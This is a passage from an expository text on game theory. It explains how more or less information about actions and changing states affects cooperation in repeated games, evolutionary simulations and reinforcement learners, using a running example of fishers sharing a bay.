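As with information about the state, a larger set of equilibrium payoffs doesn't mean that players will earn more.

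### A less sensitive alarm

*Less is More* (Kandori and Obara, 2003) presents a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which equilibrium payoffs approach full efficiency as a public signal becomes less sensitive to the players' actions. A companion paper, *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited* (2006), shows that players can sometimes use a public signal better by combining it with their private knowledge of their own past actions.

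An example set in the bay shows how a less sensitive signal can help. Suppose a public alarm goes off with probability 0.1 if neither fisher overfishes, p if one does, and 0.9 if both do. As p falls towards 0.1, a lone overfisher becomes harder to detect. Fishers who follow Green and Porter's plan then need harsher wars to deter cheating, until no war is harsh enough.

They can instead test each other secretly:

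1. Each fisher normally holds back, but overfishes in a few seasons chosen at random. These are the tests.
2. A fisher ignores any alarm that goes off in a season when they held back.
3. If the alarm goes off during a fisher's own test, that fisher starts overfishing every season. After each quiet season, there is some chance that they return to normal.

During a test, the alarm goes off with probability 0.9 if the neighbour is also overfishing and only p if the neighbour is holding back. The neighbour doesn't know which seasons are tests, so the threat applies in every season. With the right frequency of tests and chance of forgiveness, each fisher is always indifferent between holding back and overfishing, and so is willing to follow the plan. Kandori and Obara's strategy in the companion paper also has two modes, and a player's best reply doesn't depend on which mode the other is in.

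If the fishers are very patient, the tests can be so rare that they barely reduce earnings. Each fisher then earns 3 − 0.1/(p − 0.1) under Green and Porter's plan and 3 − p/(0.9 − p) with secret tests.

| Chance p of an alarm if one fisher overfishes | Punish after any alarm | Punish only after an alarm in one's own test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.2 | 2.00 | 2.71 |
| 0.1 | Cooperation fails | 2.88 |

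With secret tests, a lower p means fewer mistaken punishments. If the alarm were also less likely to go off when neither fisher overfished, p could fall further and earnings would approach 3. Less patient fishers have to test more often. If δ is 0.9 and p is 0.1, they must test in about 9% of seasons, and each earns about 2.59.

In this example, the less sensitive alarm is not a garbled version of the more sensitive one, because it responds just as strongly when both fishers overfish. The gain comes from making the alarm better suited to secret tests, and adding random errors would not have the same effect.

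### Holding readings back

Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce showed in 1991 that players can gain from receiving the same readings less often, in batches. Suppose the price is again misleading 10% of the time, but the fishers now learn two seasons' prices together and start a war only if both were low.

If both fishers are honest, a war starts after 1 in 100 pairs of seasons. If one of them overfishes in one of the two seasons, this rises to 9 in 100. To deter that, the war has to cost 1/0.08 = 12.5, ten times as much as when they saw each price immediately. But honest fishers now lose an average of 0.125 every two seasons instead of every season, so mistaken wars cost them half as much, ignoring discounting between the two seasons.

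The delay is essential because if the fishers saw a high first price immediately, they would know that no war could follow, and both would overfish in the second season.

Longer delays reduce the cost further but require far more patience, because each added season makes the necessary war about ten times as costly. With a two-season delay, δ must be about 0.88, compared with 0.40 when the fishers see each price immediately.

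Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce found that when the interest rate is low, reporting information sooner and letting players change their actions more often always reduce the scope for cooperation. They considered only strongly symmetric equilibria, in which both players always act alike. If signals could identify who cheated, patient players could avoid most of the waste without delaying reports.

### Knowing what others can see

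In *Information can wreck cooperation*, Kamada and Kominers (2010) answer Kandori's theorem with an example of a repeated game in which players get private signals whose structure changes over time. The set of equilibrium payoffs can shrink if the players learn more about what their opponents can observe.

A simpler case, with public reports, shows one way this kind of knowledge can do harm. Suppose an inspector visits the bay in half of all seasons, chosen at random, and publishes both catches. If the fishers don't know in advance when the inspector will come, they can hold back in every season and earn 3 each, provided δ is at least 1/2. If they know the dates, both overfish whenever no inspection is due, because nobody would find out. Each then earns at most 2 on average, however patient they are.

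In both cases the inspector reports the same facts about past catches. Knowing the dates helps a fisher only to choose when to cheat.

Wen and Zheng (2024), in *An observability paradox in linked enforcement*, find another exception when players meet in several repeated games at once. Observing at least one of the games imperfectly can make efficient cooperation more likely, through a spillover between the games.

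### Data that helps a cartel member cheat

*Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) studies firms that divide up markets. Each firm has a home market, where it can produce most cheaply, and agrees to stay out of the others. Sugaya and Wolitzky ask whether the firms should share detailed data on past prices and sales, which some real cartels hid even from their own members.

More data can help the firms catch cheats and set better joint prices, but it also helps a cheat choose which markets to enter and what to charge there. Sugaya and Wolitzky's main theorem covers the case where the only remaining effect is the help to cheats. It assumes that a firm can always tell when a rival enters its home market, knows enough about local demand to set the best price there, and can observe everyone's costs. Under these conditions, and some technical assumptions about the signals,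 more informative data never lowers the discount factor that the firms need for full cooperation, and can raise it.

In one example, each pair of markets always has one with strong demand and one with weak demand, so total industry sales don't show which markets are strong. A firm knows demand in its own market, and therefore in the paired market, but has to guess about the rest.

Suppose ten firms produce for free at home and at a cost of 1 elsewhere. Buyers in each market demand s − p units at price p, where s is 4 in a strong market and 3 in a weak one. Each market has a 90% chance of staying the same from one round to the next. The table follows from the example's formulas.

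| What firms see, apart from their own prices and sales | Most a firm can gain by cheating | δ needed for full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Only total industry sales | 10.4 | 0.79 |
| Every firm's prices and sales | 12.7 | 0.82 |

A firm that sees only the total does best by undercutting the weak-market price everywhere, so it charges too little in strong markets. A firm that sees all the data can charge nearly the full local price in each market. If strong and weak markets changed places at random each round, past data wouldn't help the better-informed firm, and the two discount factors would be equal.

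If entry is hard to detect, or if firms need data from elsewhere to set their own prices, an intermediate amount of sharing can be best. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, the best amount falls as demand becomes more persistent and rises as firms become more patient.

They also show that privacy can help even when demand and costs never change. A collusive plan may still have to treat some rounds differently, and a firm could use detailed records to see when cheating would be most profitable.

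Kandori's argument doesn't apply to these firms, because nothing can force a firm to act on a garbled version of what it privately knows. His theorem differs from the exceptions mainly in assuming that players act only on what everyone has already seen. Kandori and Obara's players also use their own secret past actions, while Kamada and Kominers's players and the cartel members have private signals. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce instead change when players see the signal, which the theorem holds fixed.

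### When the state changes too

Even with public signals, Kandori's theorem can fail if the state changes between rounds. In these games everyone sees the current state but gets only a noisy signal of past actions. The next state may also be evidence about those actions, so a signal can be judged by what it and the next state reveal together. In 2019 Daehyun Kim gave an example in which making the signal more informative in this sense shrinks the set of equilibrium payoffs at a fixed discount factor.

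The same thing can happen in the bay. Suppose that in half of seasons, at random, the fish stay away and nobody earns anything. At the start of each season, the fishers see whether the fish have come and hear a public report on whether anyone overfished in the previous season. The old report is right 80% of the time. The new report is always right when the fish are away but only 65% of the time when they have come, which averages to 82.5%. Combined with seeing whether the fish have come, the new report is more informative in Blackwell's sense than the old one.

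| Discount factor | Best average per season with fish, old report | Best average per season with fish, new report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 2.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 2.67 | 2.59 |
| 0.75 | 2.67 | 3.00 |

When the fish are away, the fishers can't punish anyone until the fish return. Impatient fishers care too little about such a delayed punishment, so the new report is least useful to them when it is most accurate. More patient fishers can wait, and they avoid all mistaken punishments by relying on reports that are never wrong.

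Kandori's proof fails here because it averages the payoffs that follow different readings. If the next state counts as part of the reading, the average may mix payoffs from a season with fish and a season without, and the fishers may not be able to achieve that average in the season that arrives. Kim also found that the result holds at any discount factor under a stricter condition, which requires the signal to be more informative after every possible change of state. The new report doesn't meet this condition because it is less accurate when the fish come.

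Kim and Obara recover the theorem for very patient players, using a broader ranking that they call weighted garbling. Let p(t, y | s, a) be the probability that state t and reading y follow state s and actions a under one monitoring system, and let p′ be the same for another. The first system is a weighted garbling of the second if

p(t, y | s, a) = Σ γₛ(t′, y′) φₛ(t, y | t′, y′) p′(t′, y′ | s, a),

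where the sum runs over the second system's states and readings, φ is an ordinary garbling, and the weights γ are never negative and don't depend on the actions. If every weight is 1, this is Blackwell's condition applied to the signal and next state together. Other weights allow the comparison to count some readings more heavily and leave others out.

They illustrate the idea with a sharper signal that arrives only sometimes. Suppose the fish always come, and the fishers can use either a price that is wrong 20% of the time or an audit that is wrong 10% of the time. The price arrives every season, but the audit takes place in one season in five, at random and without warning. Neither signal is more informative than the other in Blackwell's sense, but the price is a weighted garbling of the audit. The weights are 5 for each audit result and 0 for seasons without an audit, and the garbling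 reverses one audit result in eight.

| Monitoring | Each fisher earns | δ needed |
|---|---|---|
| Price every season | 2.67 | 0.50 |
| Audit one season in five | 2.88 | 0.77 |

With audits, the fishers ignore seasons without an audit and make the punishment after a bad result severe enough to make up for them. This requires more patience, so at a δ of 0.6 only the price supports cooperation. When δ is above 0.77, the audit is better because it leads to fewer mistaken punishments for each act of cheating it deters. By the same reasoning, very patient players can do as well with rare but perfect inspections as they could by seeing every move.

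Kim and Obara prove that if monitoring system A is a weighted garbling of system B, then as δ approaches 1, players can sustain at least the same payoffs under B as under A, whatever state they start in. This requires that the players' equilibrium payoffs can vary independently. They prove a separate version for strongly symmetric equilibria, where mistaken punishments hurt everyone and better monitoring can help most. In games where very patient players can already reach full efficiency, a better signal can't raise their best payoff.

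The ranking can't compare the forecasts in Kloosterman's theorem, because they aren't signals about hidden actions.

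## Simulated populations with and without knowledge of the state

Theorems about repeated games usually show what players can sustain once they have the right plan, not whether they will find it. Evolutionary models instead follow a population of players who use simple rules and copy others who earn more. They don't calculate best replies or think about anyone else's beliefs. Information about the state gives these players more rules to try, and its effect on cooperation depends on which rules spread.

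### How the simulations work

Kleshnina and colleagues compared informed and uninformed populations in tens of thousands of small games. In each round, a player can pay a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. This is called a donation game, and it is a prisoner's dilemma whenever b is greater than c. The benefit is b₁ in the good state and b₂ in the poor state. In the main examples, b₁ = 1.8, b₂ = 1.3 and c = 1, which gives the following payoffs.

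| One player's choice | Other cooperates, good state | Other cooperates, poor state | Other defects, either state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.8 | 0.3 | −1 |
| Defect | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0 |

As before, each of the six numbers in a game's transition list is the chance that the next round is in the good state. The first three apply after two, one or no players cooperate in the good state, and the last three apply after the same outcomes in the poor state.

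Each player follows a rule that depends only on the last round. Win-stay lose-shift, for example, cooperates if both players made the same choice last round and defects otherwise. Informed players have 256 such rules, including the 16 open to uninformed players, which do the same thing in both states.

Players do the opposite of what they intended 1% of the time, and some rules recover from these mistakes better than others. Two players who follow win-stay lose-shift soon return to cooperation, while two who follow Grim, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation, defect from the first mistake until both cooperate by mistake in the same round.

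Each pair plays infinitely many rounds, and later payoffs count as much as earlier ones. The two rules, the error rate and the transition list determine how often the pair is in each of the eight combinations of state and actions. Kleshnina and colleagues used these frequencies to calculate the players' average payoffs and cooperation rate.

The population has 100 players. At regular intervals, one of them compares its payoff π with the payoff π′ of a randomly chosen role model, and copies the role model's rule with probability

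1 / (1 + exp[−β(π′ − π)]).

The number β is the strength of selection. If the role model earns 0.1 more, the player copies it 73% of the time when β is 10, but only half the time when β is 0. Very rarely, a player tries a random rule instead. The new rule then either dies out or takes over before another one appears. A new rule that earns as much as the old one takes over one time in a hundred.

The value of information is again the difference between the two populations' long-run cooperation rates.

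### Using the state as a clock

In the timeout game, the players stay in the good state while both cooperate. If either defects, they move to the poor state for one round and then return to the good state whatever they do. The transition list is (1, 0, 0; 1, 1, 1). When β is 10, informed populations consistently learn to cooperate, while uninformed ones mostly defect.

Win-stay lose-shift fails in this game because it returns to cooperation too soon after a player cheats. The informed players' most successful rule also cooperates after mutual cooperation in the good state, but after mutual defection it cooperates only if the current state is poor. The table shows what a player earns by cheating once against each rule and then following that rule again.

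| Round | Win-stay lose-shift | Informed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating, good state | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Next round, poor state | 0 (both defect) | 0 (both defect) |
| Next round, good state | 0.8 (both cooperate) | 0 (both defect) |
| Next round | 0.8 (good state, both cooperate) | 0.3 (poor state, both cooperate) |
| Total | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Total without cheating | 3.2 | 3.2 |

A player therefore gains by cheating against win-stay lose-shift but not against the informed rule. In general, win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium for very patient players only if b₁ is at least 2c, and here b₁ is 1.8 while 2c is 2.

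For the informed rule to be an equilibrium, players must also be willing to start cooperating again in the poor state. A player who does so earns 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8 over the next three rounds, or 1.9 in total, while one who defects earns 1.3, 0 and 0.3, or 1.6 in total. In general, the condition is that 2b₁ − b₂ is at least 2c. Here 2b₁ − b₂ is 2.3, so the informed rule is an equilibrium.

Uninformed players can't follow this rule because they can't tell the first round of punishment from the second. They can either forgive after one round of mutual defection, as in win-stay lose-shift, or never forgive, as in Grim. Informed players can use the state to keep track of the rounds.

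Kleshnina and colleagues also worked out what happens when other rules appear in an uninformed population that follows win-stay lose-shift. One such rule is to cooperate only after mutual defection. A player who follows it against win-stay lose-shift earns 1.8, 0 and 0.8 in a repeating cycle, an average of 0.87 per round. The existing players earn 0.8 with each other, so the new rule spreads. It does badly once it is common, because two players who follow it cooperate only in the poor state and average 0.15. Players who always defect can then take over.

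This benefit of information depends on the players' short memory. If uninformed players remembered two rounds, they could adopt a rule of cooperating only when both players had made the same choice in each of those rounds. This rule would produce the same punishment as the informed rule and would be an equilibrium with the same payoffs. Kleshnina and colleagues did not simulate longer memories, so their result does not show that players with longer memories would need to see the state.

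### How informed cooperation drifts apart

A small change to the timeout game reverses the result. In the version with conditional return, whose transition list is (1, 0, 0; 1, 1, 0), the players leave the poor state only if at least one of them cooperates there. Both populations now cooperate most of the time, but the uninformed population cooperates more.

Win-stay lose-shift works in this version because the environment makes the punishment for cheating harsher. After one player cheats, both defect in the poor state. They are still in that state when they resume cooperating, so each earns 0.3 in that round instead of 0.8. Cheating therefore yields 1.8, 0 and 0.3 over three rounds, a total of 2.1, compared with 2.4 for cooperating throughout. The strategy again requires 2b₁ − b₂ to be at least 2c, but players no longer need to see the state.

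Informed players can also follow win-stay lose-shift, and it is still an equilibrium for them, but it is displaced through neutral drift, the spread by chance of rules that earn about the same as the existing one. Drift is possible because some of an informed player's instructions almost never apply. For example, players can enter the good state after a round in which only one cooperated, but only if they played that round in the poor state. In a population that follows win-stay lose-shift, this takes two mistakes in close succession, so a bad instruction for this situation lowers a player's payoff very little.

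Suppose a mutant follows win-stay lose-shift with one exception: in the good state, it keeps cooperating after a round in which it cooperated alone. With a 1% error rate, this lowers the mutant's payoff by only about 0.0007 per round, so its rule can take over by chance. Players who always defect then earn 1.8, 0 and 1.3 in a repeating cycle against it, an average of 1.03, compared with 0.65 against true win-stay lose-shift. Defection spreads because the mutants earn only 0.8 with each other.

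An uninformed player couldn't have this flaw in the good state alone, because the same instruction would also apply in the poor state. A single mistake by the other player could then leave the mutant cooperating alone for many rounds, so selection would usually remove it before it became common.

The mutant is only one way defection can arise. In the simulations, Kleshnina and colleagues found that three kinds of cooperative rule were most common among informed players. All three cooperate with one another, so one can replace another almost by chance, but only one kind is subgame perfect. Drift among such rules occasionally gives defectors a chance to spread.

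Informed players cooperate less here, even though they could ignore the state and do as well as uninformed players. A lone fisher with a free sounder would choose the best plan, but an evolving population doesn't choose a plan. It can lose a good rule because the alternatives do equally well until defectors arrive.

### Counting the games

If each number in the transition list is 0 or 1, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible games. Kleshnina and colleagues examined all of them, first in the limit of weak selection, where β approaches 0. In that limit, knowing the state makes no difference to cooperation in 32 games, raises it in 16 and lowers it in 16.

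The even split between help and harm follows from symmetry, so it is little evidence about the effect of information. When β is 0, players copy each other without regard to payoffs, so every rule is equally common in the long run. Each uninformed rule has an opposite that defects whenever the first would cooperate, so uninformed populations cooperate exactly half the time in every game. Informed populations can cooperate more or less often than this because their actions depend on the state. But swapping the roles of cooperation and defection in the transition list reverses the effect, so every game in which information helps has a partner in which it does equal harm.

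In the games where information isn't neutral, whether it raises or lowers cooperation depends on whether mutual cooperation or mutual defection keeps the state fixed. Each state that mutual cooperation would preserve adds one point, and each state that mutual defection would preserve subtracts one. Information raises cooperation if the total is positive and lowers it if the total is negative. In the timeout game, mutual cooperation preserves the good state and mutual defection preserves neither state, so the total is 1. With conditional return, mutual defection also preserves the poor state, so the total is 0 and the benefit of ignorance disappears under weak selection.

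Stronger selection breaks the symmetry, and information helps much more often than it harms.

| Games | Number | Effect of information on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| No chance transitions, weak selection | 64 | Neutral in 32, helps in 16, harms in 16 |
| No chance transitions, stronger selection | 64 | Neutral in 21, helps in a clear majority of the rest |
| One chance transition, stronger selection | 192 families | Neutral in 24, helps in most |
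| Every transition probability a multiple of 0.2 | 46,656 | Helps in most, harms in a minority, often only slightly |

Of the 21 games that stay neutral at every strength of selection, 15 do so because the players eventually reach a state they can never leave. The other six stay neutral because the last round's actions alone determine the next state, so anyone who remembers those actions already knows that state.

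Of the 64 games, Kleshnina and colleagues list six in which ignorance of the state increases cooperation when selection is strong and b₁ is large. The increase is at most 9 percentage points in the timeout game with conditional return, 13 in a variant where mutual defection preserves the good state, and 2 in the other four games.

These counts weight every transition list equally, but real environments may not be spread evenly across them. The two games where ignorance helps most are also quite plausible. In both, mutual cooperation leads to the good state, and the players can't leave the poor state unless someone cooperates.

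### A stock that takes time to recover

Another plausible case is a fish stock that declines as soon as anyone overfishes and then recovers slowly. Its transition list is (1, 0, 0; q, 0, 0), where q is the probability that the stock returns to the good state after each round of mutual cooperation in the poor state.

Under weak selection, the value of information in this game is exactly

V₀ = −3q(1 − q) / (64(1 + q)).

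Any defection leads to the poor state, so only five of an informed player's eight instructions ever apply, which leaves 32 rules that behave differently. For each rule, Kleshnina and colleagues calculated how often two players following it would cooperate. They then averaged the 32 results and subtracted one-half. The difference is negative for every q between 0 and 1 and lowest at q = √2 − 1 (about 0.41), where information lowers the cooperation rate by about 0.8 percentage points.

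When selection is stronger, the result depends more on q. Information tends to raise cooperation if the stock recovers quickly and lower it if recovery is slow. With β at 10 and q at 0.2, uninformed players follow win-stay lose-shift almost all the time. Informed populations settle on no single rule, partly because of a variant called ambitious win-stay lose-shift, which differs only in that it defects instead of continuing to cooperate when mutual cooperation has failed to restore the good state.

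This gives informed players a stag hunt between two rules. When q is 0.2, the players need an average of five rounds of mutual cooperation to restore the good state. The table shows how much a player loses during recovery, compared with earning 0.8 in every round. It leaves out the mistake and the round of mutual defection that follows, which are the same in all four cases.

| One player's rule | Loss if the other is ordinary | Loss if the other is ambitious |
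|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.5 | 12.9 |
| Ambitious | 3.7 | 5.7 |

The ordinary and ambitious rules are each the best reply to themselves, and everyone does better if all follow the ordinary one. But an ordinary player loses a lot against an ambitious partner, who exploits the ordinary player's patience after every failed attempt. In a population split evenly between the two rules, ambitious players lose an average of 4.7 per recovery and ordinary players lose 7.7, so the ambitious rule spreads. Once it is common, less cooperative rules can invade, and in some cases players end up always defecting.

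Uninformed players avoid this problem because they can't tell whether their cooperation has restored the good state. A player who stopped cooperating after mutual cooperation in the poor state would also have to stop in the good one.

### What these results leave open

Kleshnina and colleagues compared two extremes, in which everyone sees the state perfectly or nobody sees it. They did not simulate noisy signals or populations in which only some players are informed. In the game with the outside buyer, private tips did the most harm at intermediate levels of noise, so results for the extremes may not predict what happens between them.

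In these simulations, players who know the state also have a larger set of possible rules, so the effect of information is hard to separate from the effect of having more rules. Neutral drift undermines cooperation among informed players because their rules contain extra instructions that selection rarely tests. Kleshnina and colleagues compare their result to earlier work in which richer sets of strategies reduced cooperation for reasons unrelated to the state.

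The value of information measures cooperation, not welfare. When everyone follows the same rule, the average payoff in the main examples is 0.8 times the share of choices that are cooperation in the good state, plus 0.3 times the share that are cooperation in the poor state. A population that cooperates half the time could therefore earn 0.4 if it cooperates only in the good state, or 0.15 if only in the poor state. So a game can count as neutral even if information changes payoffs.

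Kleshnina and colleagues also replaced imitation with a process in which each player compares its rule with a random alternative, and the two timeout games gave results similar to those under imitation. In the ordinary timeout game, information then helped at every benefit and selection strength they tried. With conditional return, ignorance helped only at some benefits, error rates and mutation rates. They also tried two three-player games under weak selection, and information helped in one and harmed in the other.

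Players may be uncertain about each other rather than the state. In *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) used both timeout games to study players who see the state but must infer their partner's strategy from experience. These players update their beliefs by Bayes's rule and copy the strategy they think their partner is most likely using. They resist invasion by many simpler strategies, and can raise cooperation if tit-for-tat, which repeats the partner's last move, is absent. The study is about learning from a partner's behaviour, so it doesn't show what players gain from seeing the state.

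### A noisy view of a shared resource

Noise can also affect the resource directly, because players who misread its condition harvest too much or too little. *Bayesian eco-evolutionary game dynamics* (Patra, Das Bairagya and Chakraborty, 2025) models a very large population that shares a renewable resource. The resource level n runs from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). Each player sees n with a random error and considers the resource plentiful if the reading is above a threshold n꜀. The player then harvests at a high rate, which depletes the resource, or at a low rate, which lets it grow.

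The payoffs largely determine what the players do. When the resource looks plentiful, harvesting at the high rate is better whatever the others do, as in a prisoner's dilemma. When it looks depleted, the payoffs of the two actions are swapped, so the low rate is better whatever the others do. In the long run, everyone harvests at the low rate when the resource looks depleted and at the high rate when it looks plentiful.

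Let ω(n) be the share of players to whom the resource looks depleted. It then changes at a rate proportional to

n(1 − n)[(1 + θ)ω(n) − 1],

where θ is how strongly a low harvester helps the resource grow, relative to how strongly a high harvester depletes it. The resource grows whenever ω(n) is above 1/(1 + θ).

If players see the resource level accurately, they all hold back when it is below the threshold and harvest heavily when it is above, so the resource settles at the threshold. If their readings are almost pure noise, a fixed share n꜀ of them hold back regardless of the true level. The resource then fills up if θ is greater than (1 − n꜀)/n꜀ and disappears if θ is smaller. The table shows the long-run resource level when the threshold is 0.5.

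| Size of the error (standard deviation) | Resource level, θ = 2 | Resource level, θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

When θ is 2, the resource grows as long as a third of the players hold back. Noise helps because it makes some players hold back even when the resource is plentiful. When θ is 0.5, two-thirds must hold back, and noise makes too many of them harvest heavily when the resource is scarce.

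Patra and colleagues conclude that noisy information can keep a resource from going extinct. Their model supports this in the sense that the resource survives heavy noise if θ is large enough. But players who see the state accurately never exhaust the resource in this model, so there is no case where noise saves a resource that they would have exhausted. Compared with accurate information, noise can either fill the resource completely or destroy it.

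Accurate sight keeps the resource safe only if, as assumed here, players prefer restraint when it looks depleted. Fishers who know that a stock is nearly gone might instead race to catch what remains. If harvesting heavily were the better choice even when the resource looked depleted, everyone would always do it, and the resource would disappear however well the players could see it.

Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, use the same swapped payoffs in a model without misperception. They explain that the swap represents the need for collective restraint to restore a depleted resource, and that reusing the four payoffs avoids extra parameters. These choices are reasonable for a simple model, but they aren't evidence that people or animals become more restrained when a resource runs low.

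In Patra and colleagues' model, the payoffs rank the players' preferences and don't measure the size of their catch, so a fuller resource is a gain for conservation but not necessarily for the people who harvest it.

### Mistaking one game for another

Ignorance has a clearer effect when players can't tell a prisoner's dilemma from a game that rewards generosity. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) mixes the prisoner's dilemma with a game called "turn the other cheek", which swaps the payoffs to a lone cooperator and a lone defector. With the fishers' payoffs, a fisher who holds back alone would earn 4 in this game, and one who overfishes alone would earn nothing.

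If the generous game comes up with probability q and the fishers can't tell which game they are in, holding back alone earns 4q on average and overfishing alone earns 4(1 − q). When q is above 1/4, holding back is better whatever the neighbour does, so selection favours it in every round. When q is below 1/4, selection favours overfishing. Fishers who can tell the games apart hold back only in the generous one.

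| Chance of the generous game | Cooperation, game hidden | Cooperation, game seen | Average payoff, game hidden | Average payoff, game seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 20% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 30% | 3.0 | 1.6 |

As in the game with the outside buyer, ignorance helps because players can't tell in which rounds defection gives a higher payoff. But here cooperation is the only equilibrium for uninformed players once q is above 1/4. An evolving population can reach it from any mixture of cooperators and defectors, whereas the players in the outside-buyer game could also get stuck in mutual overfishing.

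Noise in the payoffs can have a similar effect without hiding anything from the players. *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) adds a random shock to the payoffs in each generation, the same for everybody and zero on average. If the shocks are proportional to the payoffs, cooperators and defectors can coexist in a prisoner's dilemma. With the fishers' payoffs, the share of cooperators settles at 1/2 − 1/k², where k is the size of the shocks, adjusted for the strength of selection. Cooperators make up a quarter of the population when k is 2, and die out if k is below about 1.4.

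The shocks change players' payoffs in favour of whichever type is rarer, so measuring the state more accurately would not remove the effect. Researchers who add noise to an environment therefore have to report whether the noise obscures the state or changes the payoffs.

### Sharing readings and responding to them

When players want the same outcome, poor cues do harm mostly by leading them to act on different readings of the state. *Information sharing for a coordination game in fluctuating environments* (Paarporn, Eksin and Weitz, 2018) studies two players who must both choose the action that suits the current state. If their private cues are poor, they do best to commit to one action and ignore the cues. If the cues are good, they do better by responding to them. When the players share cues that are good enough, the best strategy for the pair is a form of "majority logic" based on those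 cues.

Suppose each of two fishers earns 1 if both go to the bank with the fish, and nothing otherwise. The fish are at the north bank 60% of the time, and each fisher has a separate sounder. If the fishers can compare readings by radio, they go to the south bank only when both sounders indicate fish there.

| Accuracy of each sounder | Both always go north | Each follows their own sounder | They compare readings first |
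|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

A lone fisher should follow any sounder that is right more than 60% of the time. Two fishers who can't talk should follow their own sounders only if each is right more than about 77% of the time, because both readings have to be right. If they can share their readings, even the weakest sounder in the table is useful. In these results, as in the theorems about teams, better information never lowers the payoff from the best joint plan.

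If players compete for food instead, noise can change how many of them respond to a signal without changing what they eat. *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli* models animals that choose between two food sources. Some always go to A, some always go to B, and the rest respond to a signal about how much food B has. Each responder's signal is wrong with probability ε. If getting the signal costs almost nothing and the noise isn't too large, the share of responders at equilibrium is

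(η − λ) / [(1 − 2ε)(1 + η)(1 + λ)],

where η and λ are the amounts of food at B in good and bad times, relative to A.

Suppose B has twice as much food as A in good times and half as much in bad times. A third of the animals respond to the signal if it is perfect, 42% if it is wrong one time in ten, and 56% if it is wrong one time in five. The extra responders exactly make up for the errors, so in all three cases two-thirds of the animals are at B in good times and one-third in bad times, and each animal gets the same amount of food on average. An observer who saw more animals respond to a signal might wrongly conclude that it had become more reliable.

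All the animals in this model could respond, though some don't, which is different from withholding information from some players. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning (2024)* found the most cooperation when two learning algorithms had different information, but that information was about past moves, not the state. Kleshnina and colleagues suggest letting each player buy information about the state at a small cost, to see whether players would buy it in games where ignorance favours cooperation. Players might well buy it, because each fisher in the game with the outside buyer gained by learning the state, even though both lost when both learned it.

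## Learning algorithms that see the state imperfectly

An evolving population finds good rules by copying whoever earns more, whereas a learning algorithm learns only from its own experience. It tries actions, estimates the value of each, and shifts towards those that have done well. If it can't tell two states apart, it averages over them without allowing for the missing information. This usually, but not always, lowers what it earns.

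### Learning from a reading

Barfuss and Mann study temporal-difference learning, a standard method in computer science that also resembles the way dopamine signals in animals respond to unexpected rewards. The learner keeps an estimate Q(o, a) of the value of taking action a after reading o. After each round it updates that estimate:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α[(1 − δ)r + δ max Q(o′, ·) − Q(o, a)],

where r is the reward, o′ is the next reading, max Q(o′, ·) is the highest estimate for any action after that reading, and α is the learning rate. The bracket is the error in the old estimate. Suppose a fisher's estimate for overfishing after a "low" reading is 2. The fisher overfishes, earns 4, and gets a new reading whose best action has an estimate of 1. If δ is 0.5 and α is 0.1, the error is 2 + 0.5 − 2 = 0.5, so the estimate rises to 2.05.

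The learner chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp[βQ(o, a)], where β is the intensity of choice. The learner explores less as β rises, and when β is high, it nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate.

The method was designed for learners that see the true state. Barfuss and Mann's learners treat each reading as if it were the state, which can do damage that a hidden state alone would not. Consider a lone fisher in this bay:

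| Stock | Hold back | Overfish |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Earns 3, stays plentiful | Earns 4, becomes depleted |
| Depleted | Earns 1.5, recovers | Earns 2, stays depleted |

If δ is 0.9, holding back every season is the best plan, so a fisher who knew these rules wouldn't need a sounder. A learner with a perfect sounder discovers this plan and earns about 3. A learner with no sounder gets the same reading every season, so its estimate of future earnings is the same whichever action it takes. Only this season's earnings differ, and overfishing earns more in both states, so the learner overfishes and earns about 2. If it could remember its own last action, it would earn about 3 again, because in this bay the last action reveals the stock.

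Barfuss and Mann don't follow learners round by round. They calculate the average error for each reading and action while everyone's policy stays fixed, update the policies, and repeat. This is equivalent to learners that collect infinitely many rounds of experience before each update. From the policies and the observation function, they first work out how often each player takes each action in each state. This gives the long-run share of time P(s) that the game spends in state s. Bayes's rule then gives the probability of each state behind a reading:

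B(o, s) = O(s, o)P(s) / Σ O(s′, o)P(s′),

where the sum runs over all states s′. The learners never do this calculation. Barfuss and Mann need it to find the mixture of states that a learner is averaging over. In one test, the results closely matched a simulated learner that updated after every 1,024 rounds, and took about a hundredth of the computing time.

### One learner with poor sight

The first of the five environments has two positions, left and right. The learner earns 1 by moving to the other position and loses 1 by staying, so it needs information about its current position.

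| Chance of a wrong reading | Reward with more exploration (β = 40) | Reward with less exploration (β = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, after about 18 updates | 1, after 3 updates |
| 0.49 | 0.013, after about 600 | 0.02, after at most 250 |
| 0.5 | 0, after about 580 | About −1, in an endless cycle |

When the readings are useless, a learner without memory does best by choosing at random, which earns 0 on average. The learner that explores more finds this policy. The learner that explores less chooses "left" almost every time, gets stuck on the left, and loses 1 per round until "left" looks bad. It then switches to "right" and gets stuck there. It earns 1 at each switch, but a single reward adds nothing to an average over infinitely many rounds. A learner that updated after a few rounds would give the reward more weight, so the cycle may depend on the averaging. Barfuss and Mann suggest re-examining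 the case without the averaging.

If the learner can also remember its last action, it learns to alternate and earns 1 after at most two updates, even though its readings are still useless.

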